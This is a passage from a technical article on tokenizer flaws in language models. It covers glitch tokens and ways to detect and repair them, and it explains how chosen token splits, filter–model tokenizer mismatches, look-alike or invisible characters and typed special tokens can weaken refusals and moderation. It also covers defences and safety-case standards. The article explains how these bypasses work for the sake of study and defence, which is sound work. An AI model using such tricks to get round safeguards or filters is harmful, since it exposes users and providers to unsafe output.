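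They then showed three models examples of strings being repeated and asked them to repeat a new one. GPT-J repeated all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of the 85, and the largest repeated 43. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. A tokenizer splits random letters and digits into short, well-trained tokens, but it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single untrained token.

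A model might confuse these strings with one another because their vectors are so close together. In GPT-J, a typical vector lies about 1.00 from the average of the whole vocabulary, but the vectors for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and several other odd tokens lie only 0.063 away, so any two of them are at most about 0.126 apart. GPT-J's later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for strings that look different to a person. This near-collision happens in the model's first layer, after the tokenizer has given the strings different token IDs.

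In the largest GPT-2, however, the anomalous tokens tended to lie as far as possible from the average. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have started with differently distributed random vectors, but had not tested this.

The strangest answers came from a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it once replied, "You said 'slaught'." Rumbelow and Watkins classed 133 of 374 problematic tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", though they acknowledged that the distinction was fuzzy. The second group were mostly word fragments that the models could write inside a word but not easily alone. Later studies have set the boundary between the groups very differently.

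### Where the strings came from

Several of the strings are Reddit usernames. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token may come from davidjl123, the most active member of a forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. The user's 163,477 posts would make the name look like a common word to a program that only counts how often strings appear.

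Other glitch tokens are leftovers like "zy". *A new class of glitch tokens* traces " practition" to "practitioner" and "practitioners", which have their own tokens. In a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, " practition" appeared as a separate token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines.

Token numbers give further clues because BPE assigns them in the order it creates the tokens. The fragment " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and the username " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The two merges were consecutive, so the fragment can hardly have occurred without the rest of the name.

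A single file can be enough to create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the text used to build the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, and found that several Swiss German words in its vocabulary came from one source file that listed solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens it studied in the smallest StarCoder2. In two code models with larger vocabularies, most of the under-trained tokens it studied were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

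Both papers suggest limiting any one source's influence on the vocabulary. In the example above, a program that counted each pair at most once per author would have given "zyx" a count of one, and "hat" would probably have received the token instead.

### Finding them without trying every word

Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, developed a detection method with three steps.

The first step examines only the tokenizer. The software turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. If the result differs from the original token, ordinary text can never produce that token, which usually points to a configuration error. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable in this way. The software sets these tokens aside, along with tokens that contain only part of a character.

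The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. In most models, the length of the input vector is enough, since weight decay shrinks the vectors of unused tokens towards zero. Some models use one table both for reading tokens and for predicting the next one, and there the length is less informative. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that would have been wrong predictions, so tokens that are never right all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure how far each token's direction differs from that average:

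distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

Here e is the token's vector and u is the average. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The third step tests the most suspicious 2% of the tokens on the model itself. Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each token, which would be easy with a normal one. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it more than a 1% chance of being the next token.

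They checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose training data is public. The less often a token had occurred in training, the more untrained its vector looked, and this held for frequent tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the 2% whose vectors looked most untrained had already confirmed most of these, 175 (178 according to the paper's results table).

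*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) presents another detector, which relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster. At best, 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63.20% of those present, which makes it less useful to a developer who wants to remove all glitch tokens from a model.

### Reused tokenizers

In 2024, Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The differences between models support the idea that mismatched text is the cause:

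| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | 49 / 999 | 0.10% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

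GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the clearest comparison because they share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. OLMo had almost 18 times as many confirmed glitch tokens. Its smaller size does not explain the gap, because Pythia, a model of about OLMo's size from the same family as GPT-NeoX, had only 14 such tokens.

Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of glitch tokens, even when they come from the same company. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B use the same vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and Gemma 7B had 800. The count for Qwen is probably too low, because the method tested only 2% of the vocabulary and more than four fifths of those tokens failed.

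Glitch tokens also affect models whose weights are private. Land and Bartolo took strings that caused trouble in open models and tried them on closed models with the same or a related tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with glitch tokens of its own, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes a later, extended version of this tokenizer, with 201,088 tokens, used in the company's open-weight models.

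### From under 1% to 17%

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures. It tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it character by character and count its characters. If the model failed any of these tests, the token counted as a glitch token. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens (17.17% of its vocabulary) and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 (11.86%).

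For Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary as Llama-3.1-8B, Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556. The problem did not grow fortyfold between two versions of a model. The definitions differ, and Tang and colleagues' own recount shows how much the choice of tests matters:

| A token counts if the model fails | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
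| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Language models have difficulty spelling and counting the letters in even familiar words, because they receive each token as one unit rather than as a series of letters. A model may use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length test, so the failures aren't due to a general inability to count. This is true, but it does not show that the other tokens lacked training, because long or unusual strings may be harder to count.

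The repetition test alone still gives about 21 times Land and Bartolo's number. Their strict threshold probably explains more of the difference than their testing only 2,540 of Llama's tokens, since testing OLMo's whole vocabulary had added only 16 tokens. They counted a token only if the model was almost incapable of producing it under several prompts. Tang and colleagues counted a token after a single wrong answer and required an exact match, so a model that dropped a leading space presumably failed. They also included tokens that contain only part of a character.

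The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained. The larger one measures how often a model has trouble handling a token as a string, which also depends on the model's general ability. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but 28% fewer glitch tokens by the same tests.

Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that the newest commercial models still have glitch tokens. The Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a short phrase of ordinary words that sometimes made the model continue a text instead of answering. This is a different fault because it involves no rare vocabulary entry. Several people also could not reproduce it. The evidence on current closed models is much thinner than the measurements on open ones.

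### Repairing the model or the input

A developer could retrain the model with a better vocabulary, but this is expensive. Researchers have tried cheaper repairs, most of which alter the finished model. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects abnormal activity in the model's middle layers while it runs. GlitchEdit, which Tang, Qi and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), mixes the vectors of nearby normal tokens into the faulty ones. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on that activates when a glitch token appears.

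GlitchPatch changes the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. In the toy example, it would replace the token "zyx" with the tokens "z", "y" and "x", which spell the same text and have properly trained vectors.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token stops the tokenizer from producing it, but other tokens may need that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". If a developer deletes the merge, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces and the model starts to fail on it. When Tang and colleagues deleted these merges for all of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens, they fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones.

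GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer finish and then swaps only the glitch tokens. The work happens in advance:

1. For each glitch token, the software lists ways to spell the same text with normal tokens.
2. It ranks them by how reliably the model handles the pieces and the pairs of neighbouring pieces.
3. It tries up to eight of the best candidates in full prompts and chooses the one with the highest score, which rises with each failure fixed and falls with each new failure and each extra token.
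4. It checks this choice with separate prompts and, if it passes, stores it in a lookup table.

When the model is in use, the system only has to look up each glitch token in the table. Searching in advance for the best sequence for each token fixed 85% to 89% of glitch tokens on three models, compared with 38% to 44% for splitting each one at its last merge.

Across all ten models, the average results were:

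| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GlitchProber | Activity in the middle layers | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's vector | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | A small trained add-on | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | The token sequence | 85.10% |

The team that designed the winning method also ran the comparison, though GlitchEdit was the same team's earlier work. The ranking stayed the same when the team counted only repetition failures. GlitchPatch made no normal token worse because, by design, its table never applies to normal tokens.

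About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no usable alternative, for instance because they are already single characters or bytes. The table also works for only one version of a model, so a provider has to rebuild it after every update. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors.

The fix rate overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues also tested five models on questions about names that contained glitch tokens, on copying sentences and on completing code. The fix raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

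### Security or plain reliability

In a harmless example from the same paper, a model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, correctly described a library of icons for websites. When asked about "Fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts. A programmer who looked up the one-word name would have got a wrong answer even though nobody had attacked the model.

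Most glitch tokens probably cause this kind of trouble, and not very often. Even by Tang and colleagues' broad definition, only 1.9% of the items in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token, although the share was 7.6% for the programming benchmark. GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases, counting each model separately. The repair corrected five wrong answers, made two right answers wrong, and did not change whether the answer was correct in the other 482 cases.

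But an attacker can choose rare strings deliberately. In the paper that introduced GlitchEdit, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens can weaken the safeguards of many language models and moderation systems. In their tests, editing the vectors cut the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. They disclosed the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first of those figures comes from a test designed to provoke failures. In the safety test for GlitchPatch, the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, and the repaired models to 6.1%. The starting rates in the two tests differ too much for either to be a good guide to the risk in everyday use. In both tests, repairing the tokens removed most of the unsafe answers, which is good evidence that the tokens contributed to them.

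Glitch tokens can also disrupt software that processes untrusted text. Land and Bartolo found a character that appeared to make GPT-4o end its output. An agent summarizing a web page containing that character might stop early without anyone noticing. In a related configuration fault, StarCoder2's vocabulary lacked one rare byte, and its tokenizer replaced that byte with the end-of-document marker. Text from outside should never produce such a marker, even by accident.

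Land and Bartolo recommend that developers process text in the same way when they build the tokenizer, train the model and run it, and that they build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data. They also recommend testing for unreachable tokens before training and looking for under-trained ones after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. For a finished model, a provider can filter known glitch tokens out of incoming text or replace them. GlitchPatch replaces them, and it increased response times by less than 0.1% on average.

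## One text, several token sequences

GlitchPatch can swap a faulty token for others because a tokenizer's vocabulary can usually encode the same text in several ways. A model trains almost entirely on the canonical tokenization, the sequence its tokenizer normally produces. A different sequence for the same text decodes to identical bytes but produces different numbers in the model's first layer.

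Related mismatches occur when a safety filter and the model it protects use different tokenizers, or when two strings look identical on screen but contain different characters.

### Counting the ways to split a word

The word "cat" has two gaps between its letters, and a tokenizer can cut or not cut at each, giving 2 × 2 = 4 possible splits: cat, c·at, ca·t and c·a·t. A word of n letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible splits, but the tokenizer can use only those whose pieces are all in its vocabulary. The small vocabulary built in the previous section contains "at" and "cat" but not "ca", so it rules out ca·t and allows the other three.

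*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into p·enguin although peng·uin is just as valid. The number of possible splits multiplies with each word, so a sentence of ten words with three splits each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, token sequences.

Ordinary typing never produces these alternative sequences, because byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order. They reach a model only if someone supplies token numbers directly, if software such as GlitchPatch creates them on purpose, or if the model generates them itself.

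### How well models read unusual splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models 20 benchmarks in which the questions had unusual splits. None of the models had trained on such input. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average:

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
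| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored best on normal text also coped best with odd splits, and finer splits generally did more damage.

These percentages somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because about half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On one science test, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. Most questions in that test have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, which would count as keeping about a third of the original performance. Robustness also varies between languages, as Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

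An unusual split sometimes improves accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100·000·0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1·000·000, accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into single characters raised accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%.

Models become able to answer such prompts sensibly when developers train them to follow instructions. Before that training, the models often partly understood the text but replied in garbled spelling, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model mistakes oddly split text for misspelled text. A model that has only learned to continue documents then imitates the supposed mistakes, whereas one trained on separate questions and answers doesn't copy the style of the question.

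### Mostly small effects, with exceptions

A benchmark records only whether an answer is right, so it can miss smaller shifts in a model's probabilities. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured how one extra cut in the tokenization changes the probability that OLMo-2-7B, before instruction tuning, gives to a fixed continuation of a sentence.

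Their unit is the nat, which comes from the natural logarithm. If a model gives a continuation probability p, the loss is −ln p nats, so raising the loss by d nats divides the probability by eᵈ, where e is about 2.718.

The experiment covered all 526 possible single cuts in 20 short sentences. The median effect was a 0.11-nat rise in the loss on the continuation, which lowers its probability by about 10%, but 39% of the cuts made the continuation more likely. The largest effect was a rise of 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by about 56, and came from cutting "river" into riv·er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over". The worst tenth of the cuts that raised the loss accounted for a third of the total increase.

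The effect of a cut is hard to predict. Wolf and colleagues tried to explain the size of the effect using the sentence and seven properties of the cut, including its position and the token's rarity and length. Together these explained only 23% of the variation, so a developer can't simply list the dangerous cuts and test those.

Further cuts increased the damage in all 16 sentences, though at different rates. In nine sentences, each new cut tended to do more harm than the one before, in four it tended to do less, and three showed no clear trend. Program code was more sensitive than Wikipedia prose, with a median effect of 0.29 nats per cut compared with 0.13.

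A model can thus understand a prompt that is split into different tokens and still respond to it differently. Geh and colleagues found that deliberately chosen splits can weaken language models' safeguards without changing the text of the request.

### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues' remedy, consistency training, teaches a model to respond to every split of a prompt as it responds to the canonical one:

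1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference.
2. The reference reads a prompt in its canonical form and writes a response.
3. The model in training reads the same prompt in canonical form and in eight random splits.
4. At each position in the response, the software compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. It then adjusts the model in training to reduce the difference, using the canonical prompt and the two splits with the largest mismatch.

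If p(v) is the reference's probability for token v, and q(v) is the other model's, the mismatch at one position is

Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)).

It is zero only if the two models agree on every token. The method needs no human labels because it uses the model's normal behaviour as the target.

Only the prompt's split is varied, and the response stays canonical. Wolf and colleagues prove that this leaves the best achievable loss unchanged, since a prompt carries the same information however it is split. Varying the response would raise that loss. If a word had four equally likely splits, even a perfect model could assign each one only a quarter of the word's probability, which adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the loss. Models trained on varied responses also produce non-canonical splits. In one such model, 42% of output tokens departed from the canonical sequence, compared with less than 0.1% when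 only the prompts varied.

The team tested the trained models on 200 harmful requests that had not appeared in training, and searched for new hostile splits against each model. An automatic judge decided which answers were unsafe. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Unsafe answers, before → after | General knowledge | School mathematics | Following instructions |
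| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

Because the attack targeted each model afresh, this is much better evidence than a test with old attacks. The absolute rates are less certain. A person checked 56 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe in an earlier round and found harmful help in only 39. A second automatic judge gave lower rates throughout, but it also rated all the trained models safer than the original.

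The losses on the two smaller models are large enough to deter a developer. A variant that matches the models' internal activations, at the end of the prompt and along the response, also brought Gemma's rate down to 9.5%. It lowered Gemma's scores by only 1.1 points on general knowledge, 7.7 on mathematics and 13.7 on instruction-following. Llama also refused 19% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6%.

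The training also protected the models against misspelled prompts, which fits Zheng and colleagues' idea that models treat odd splits as spelling mistakes. It did not reliably protect them against attacks that add text. On OLMo and Gemma, the version in the table made one such attack more successful. A version that matches activations only at the end of the prompt made that attack less successful on all three models, but it lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points.

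### Why harmless prompts were not enough

Running this training on harmless prompts alone, which would be convenient for developers, lowered OLMo's rate of unsafe answers only from 40.0% to 31.5%. A control trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, without varying how they were split into tokens, did about as well, at 32.5%.

Training on harmless prompts removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer activations for unusual and canonical splits of a harmful prompt. The remaining difference evidently included the part on which refusal depends.

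Wolf and colleagues looked for that part with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in canonical form, and trained a second probe to identify the topic of a harmful request. Under attack, the refusal probe failed far more than the topic probe:

| Input to the original model | Harmful requests recognized | Topics identified |
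| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random splits, as fine as those in the attack | 60% | 57% |
| Splits chosen by the attack | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%, so the model still retained a fair amount of information about the request's topic. The attack degraded this information no more than random splits did, but it suppressed much more of the refusal signal.

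The part of the model that acts on this signal still worked. When the researchers added the missing signal back, the model refused 79% of the attacked requests it had previously answered unsafely, while a random signal of the same strength produced no refusals. This experiment tests the mechanism and is not a usable defence, since in an earlier round the same intervention also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

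After consistency training on a mixture of prompts, about 28% of them harmful requests, the original probe recognized 92% of the attacked harmful requests. After training on harmless prompts alone, it recognized 33%, hardly more than before any training. The model already refused harmful requests in their canonical tokenization, but it needed training on such requests to keep refusing them when they were split differently. A model trained only on harmful requests refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

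The probes covered only 63 held-out harmful requests and one model, OLMo, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other requests or models. For OLMo, the difference between the two training mixtures is large enough to be convincing.

### When a filter and a model disagree

Many services check a prompt with a small classifier before passing it to the main model. The classifier and the main model usually have different tokenizers. One may have a single token for "penguin" while the other splits it into "p" and "enguin", so the classifier evaluates a different token sequence from the one the main model processes.

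A filter and the main model may split the same text into different tokens. For most text this makes no practical difference, because each was trained on its own tokenization. But the filter approves text based on its own tokens, and the main model may extract meaning that the filter missed. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) reports that such differences have let unwanted text past filters in a form the protected system could still interpret.

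### Characters that only look the same

The Latin letter x and the Cyrillic letter х usually look identical. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, the Latin letter takes up one byte and the Cyrillic letter two. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in collections of text, calls such look-alikes homoglyphs.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, distinguish four kinds of change that a reader won't notice:

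| Change | Why the text looks normal | Legitimate use of the characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-alike letters | Two alphabets share a shape | Writing in those alphabets |
| Invisible characters | The character has no shape or width | Controlling whether neighbouring letters join |
| Reordering | Hidden codes change the display order | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English |
| Deletion | A control code erases a character on screen | Hardly any in text meant for a model |

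The tests covered eight systems, including commercial ones from Google, Microsoft and IBM, on tasks such as translation, recognizing toxic comments and judging the mood of a text. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four changes, and the attackers needed only the systems' outputs. A single change could noticeably reduce performance, and three could make most of the systems useless.

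Search engines had the same problem. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with invisible characters added returned none. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that unusual encodings could control which results Google and Bing displayed for particular searches.

Some of the older systems in *Bad Characters* replaced every character they didn't know with a single "unknown" token. Most current language models can represent any character as bytes, so they don't lose it completely, but a common word containing an unusual character still reaches them as a rare token sequence.

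### Markers reserved for the system

A chat model receives a conversation as one token sequence. Special tokens mark where the developer's instructions end, where the user's turn begins and where the model should answer. When a user types the text of a special token, the tokenizer should encode it as ordinary tokens that spell it out. If the tokenizer produces the special token instead, outside text can pass for part of the conversation's structure. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports that attackers can abuse special tokens to weaken the safeguards of online services.

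StarCoder2's mishandling of one rare byte accidentally had a similar effect. The basic precaution is to tokenize outside text in a mode that yields only ordinary tokens and have the server add the markers afterwards.

### What companies have fixed

Boucher and colleagues told the affected companies about the character attacks and suggested defences. More than two years later, Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, found virtually no changes except in Google Translate, which had become robust to look-alikes and invisible characters but not to reordering.

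The response was much better when Boucher applied similar tricks to program code, where a human reviewer could see one program while the computer ran another. After a 99-day disclosure process, GitHub and the editor Visual Studio Code began to flag the hidden text-direction codes, the makers of the Rust and GCC compilers added warnings, and the Unicode Consortium set up a working group. But GitHub's warning did not cover look-alike or invisible characters, and the maintainers of Java closed the report as "Not a Bug".

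Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and data scientists are less used to shipping urgent fixes than systems programmers are. Security and machine-learning teams may also each expect the other to act. The cost of retraining is a weak excuse here, since most of Boucher's proposed defences clean the text before it reaches the model.

### Comparing the defences

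No single measure deals with all of these mismatches:

| Defence | What it addresses | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only text and tokenize on the server | Chosen splits | No help once people can run the model themselves |
| Consistency training | Chosen splits | Lower accuracy |
| One tokenizer for filter and model | Filter mismatch | A new filter for each new vocabulary |
| Models that read bytes | Chosen splits and filter mismatch | Much longer sequences |
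| Unicode cleaning | Some look-alike and hidden characters | Damage to some legitimate text |
| Reading text from a rendered picture | Most look-alike and hidden characters | Reading errors and extra computing |

Tokenizing on the server is the obvious choice for a hosted service. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the attack they studied requires control over token numbers, so it affects only models whose weights are public and services that accept token numbers. A provider that accepts only text prevents this attack without reducing accuracy. Outside developers can then no longer regroup digits or repair glitch tokens, but the provider can do both.

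Consistency training is more useful where the provider has no such control, but its value is limited there too, since anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it. It probably helps most when a company runs an open model for its customers and has good reason to accept token IDs from them.

A shared tokenizer guarantees that the filter and the main model receive the same sequence, but they may still interpret it differently. Sharing one is also inconvenient, because developers usually build a filter from a small existing model with its own vocabulary. Changing the type of tokenizer may be another option. In Evans and colleagues' tests, the technique worked on filters that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, a similar method, but not on those that used Unigram, which compares whole candidate splits and picks the most probable one. That result concerns only one technique, and an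 attacker who adapted to Unigram might do better.

Models that process text as bytes have only one sequence for each text, because their vocabulary is little more than the 256 byte values. The sequences are longer, so "penguin" takes seven steps instead of two. Look-alikes are still a problem, because the Latin and Cyrillic letters have different bytes. Boucher argues that a model without a fixed dictionary would still have trouble with invisible characters, which make the input unlike its training data, and with reordered text, which the model receives in the wrong order.

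Unicode normalization converts equivalent character sequences to a single standard sequence. It comes in four forms, based on two kinds of equivalence, as *Data interference* explains. Canonical equivalence covers different codes for the same character, such as é stored as one code or as an e followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants such as a raised 2 and an ordinary 2, so normalization can turn 5² into 52. Neither kind covers the Latin x and the Cyrillic х, which look alike, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

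Look-alikes therefore need a separate rule, but converting every one to a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian text. Boucher proposes checking for words that mix alphabets, since people often switch languages within a sentence but rarely within a word. Software could convert such a word to its main alphabet or flag it. This check misses look-alikes from the same alphabet, such as a small l and a capital I.

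Deleting invisible characters also causes problems for some languages. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a paper on how GPT models read program code, describes an invisible character that keeps two neighbouring letters from joining. Persian spelling uses it routinely, so a filter that strips it damages correct Persian but not English. It is also hard to tell which characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked 235 control and formatting characters in three kinds of display and found 130 that left no visible trace, but warns that the result depends on the software. Boucher recommends handling direction codes by rearranging the text into the order a reader sees, which preserves mixed Arabic and English better than deleting the codes would.

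The most thorough defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the model gets what a person would see. In Boucher's test on a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on normal text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread it. Better software would reduce that loss, but the system would still depend on an additional image front end.

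Whichever method a developer chooses, they have to clean the text once, before it goes to both the filter and the main model. If only the filter receives the cleaned copy, the main model gets the original text, which the filter never checked.

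## What safety standards and AI safety cases ask about preprocessing

In industries where a mistake can kill people, companies often have to justify even programming decisions that look minor, such as choosing a scaler that reads every pixel or cleaning text once for both a filter and a model, before a product goes into use. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases as an established technique in safety-critical engineering that has spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings, cars that use machine learning, and AI systems in general.

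Road vehicle standards address the front end most directly. They mention sensors, windscreens and misleading sensor data, but one of the main standards leaves deliberate attacks to a separate security standard. Guidance on safety cases for general-purpose AI covers the front end through general requirements, such as stating every assumption.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective is the claim that the system is safe enough. The evidence supports this claim, the argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective has to be about the outcome, so a developer can't replace it with the claim that the design follows a standard or that the tests were the best available.

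Several recent AI safety cases use a format called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an argument is the rule that links evidence and smaller claims to the claim under examination. An engineer might apply the format to image downscaling like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | No upload can show the model a hidden picture that a person would miss at full size |
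| Argument | If the scaler averages whole blocks of pixels, a large change in the output needs a large change in the original |
| Sub-claim 1 | The scaler gives every pixel in a block the same weight |
| Evidence for 1 | The source code of the library version in use |
| Sub-claim 2 | Every image goes through this scaler |
| Evidence for 2 | Test images sent through the finished product |
| Scope | Replacement of one picture by another, not adversarial examples |

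Sub-claim 2 is easier to get wrong. In older versions of PyTorch, for example, a program could call the right function and still get the wrong kernel because of the image's format.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, includes generic templates for defeaters and uses a sensor as its example of a machine-learning component. Other templates cover hazard analysis, a separate safety monitor, and changes to a system over time.

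### ISO 21448 and the limits of sensors

A car can behave dangerously even when every part works as its makers intended. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers systems that have no hardware or software faults but cannot cope with the conditions they meet. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with those faults.

Most of the front-end weaknesses in the earlier sections are of this second kind. A rolling shutter that records stripes under a flickering lamp isn't broken, and inaudible voice commands pass through converters and filters that work correctly. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, names analogue-to-digital converters and signal filters in its safety assessment of automated lane centring, but as components that might be faulty.

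The introduction to ISO 21448 names poor robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause of hazards. It adds that an evaluation may need to consider physical factors such as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and vibration where a sensor is mounted. Clause 7.3.3 covers insufficiencies related to sensors and actuators, and clause 10.3 covers verifying that sensing works. A note to definition 3.27 describes the scene perceived by a car or driver as a "potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", which is close to the distinction between an input x and the processed version Φ(x) that the model receives.

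ISO defines a triggering condition as a circumstance that sets off an unsafe reaction (definition 3.30). In its example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Infrared light that makes a camera misread a sign would also fit the definition.

Clause 1 of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A table in the standard's introduction assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 and several other standards do cover electromagnetic interference from a vehicle's surroundings.

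The same physical effect can therefore fall under different standards depending on whether someone caused it deliberately. ISO 21448 covers the misreading of a sign that a badly placed heat lamp floods with infrared light, but projecting the same light on purpose is an attack and falls under a security standard. This division is harmless if a manufacturer applies both standards and its safety and security teams talk to each other. But the safety team may assume that the security team handles deliberate light attacks, while the security team concentrates on networks and software updates. Boucher suspected a similar gap between security and machine-learning teams.

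An earlier version of the standard, ISO (2019), listed resolution, bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio among the sensor characteristics to verify. It also suggested adding noise to inputs and, for cameras, flipping images or altering patches of them. These tests can reveal fragile designs, but random noise is a poor substitute for deliberate attacks, as Zhang, Mi and colleagues found with speech tokenizers.

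### Resizing in ISO/PAS 8800

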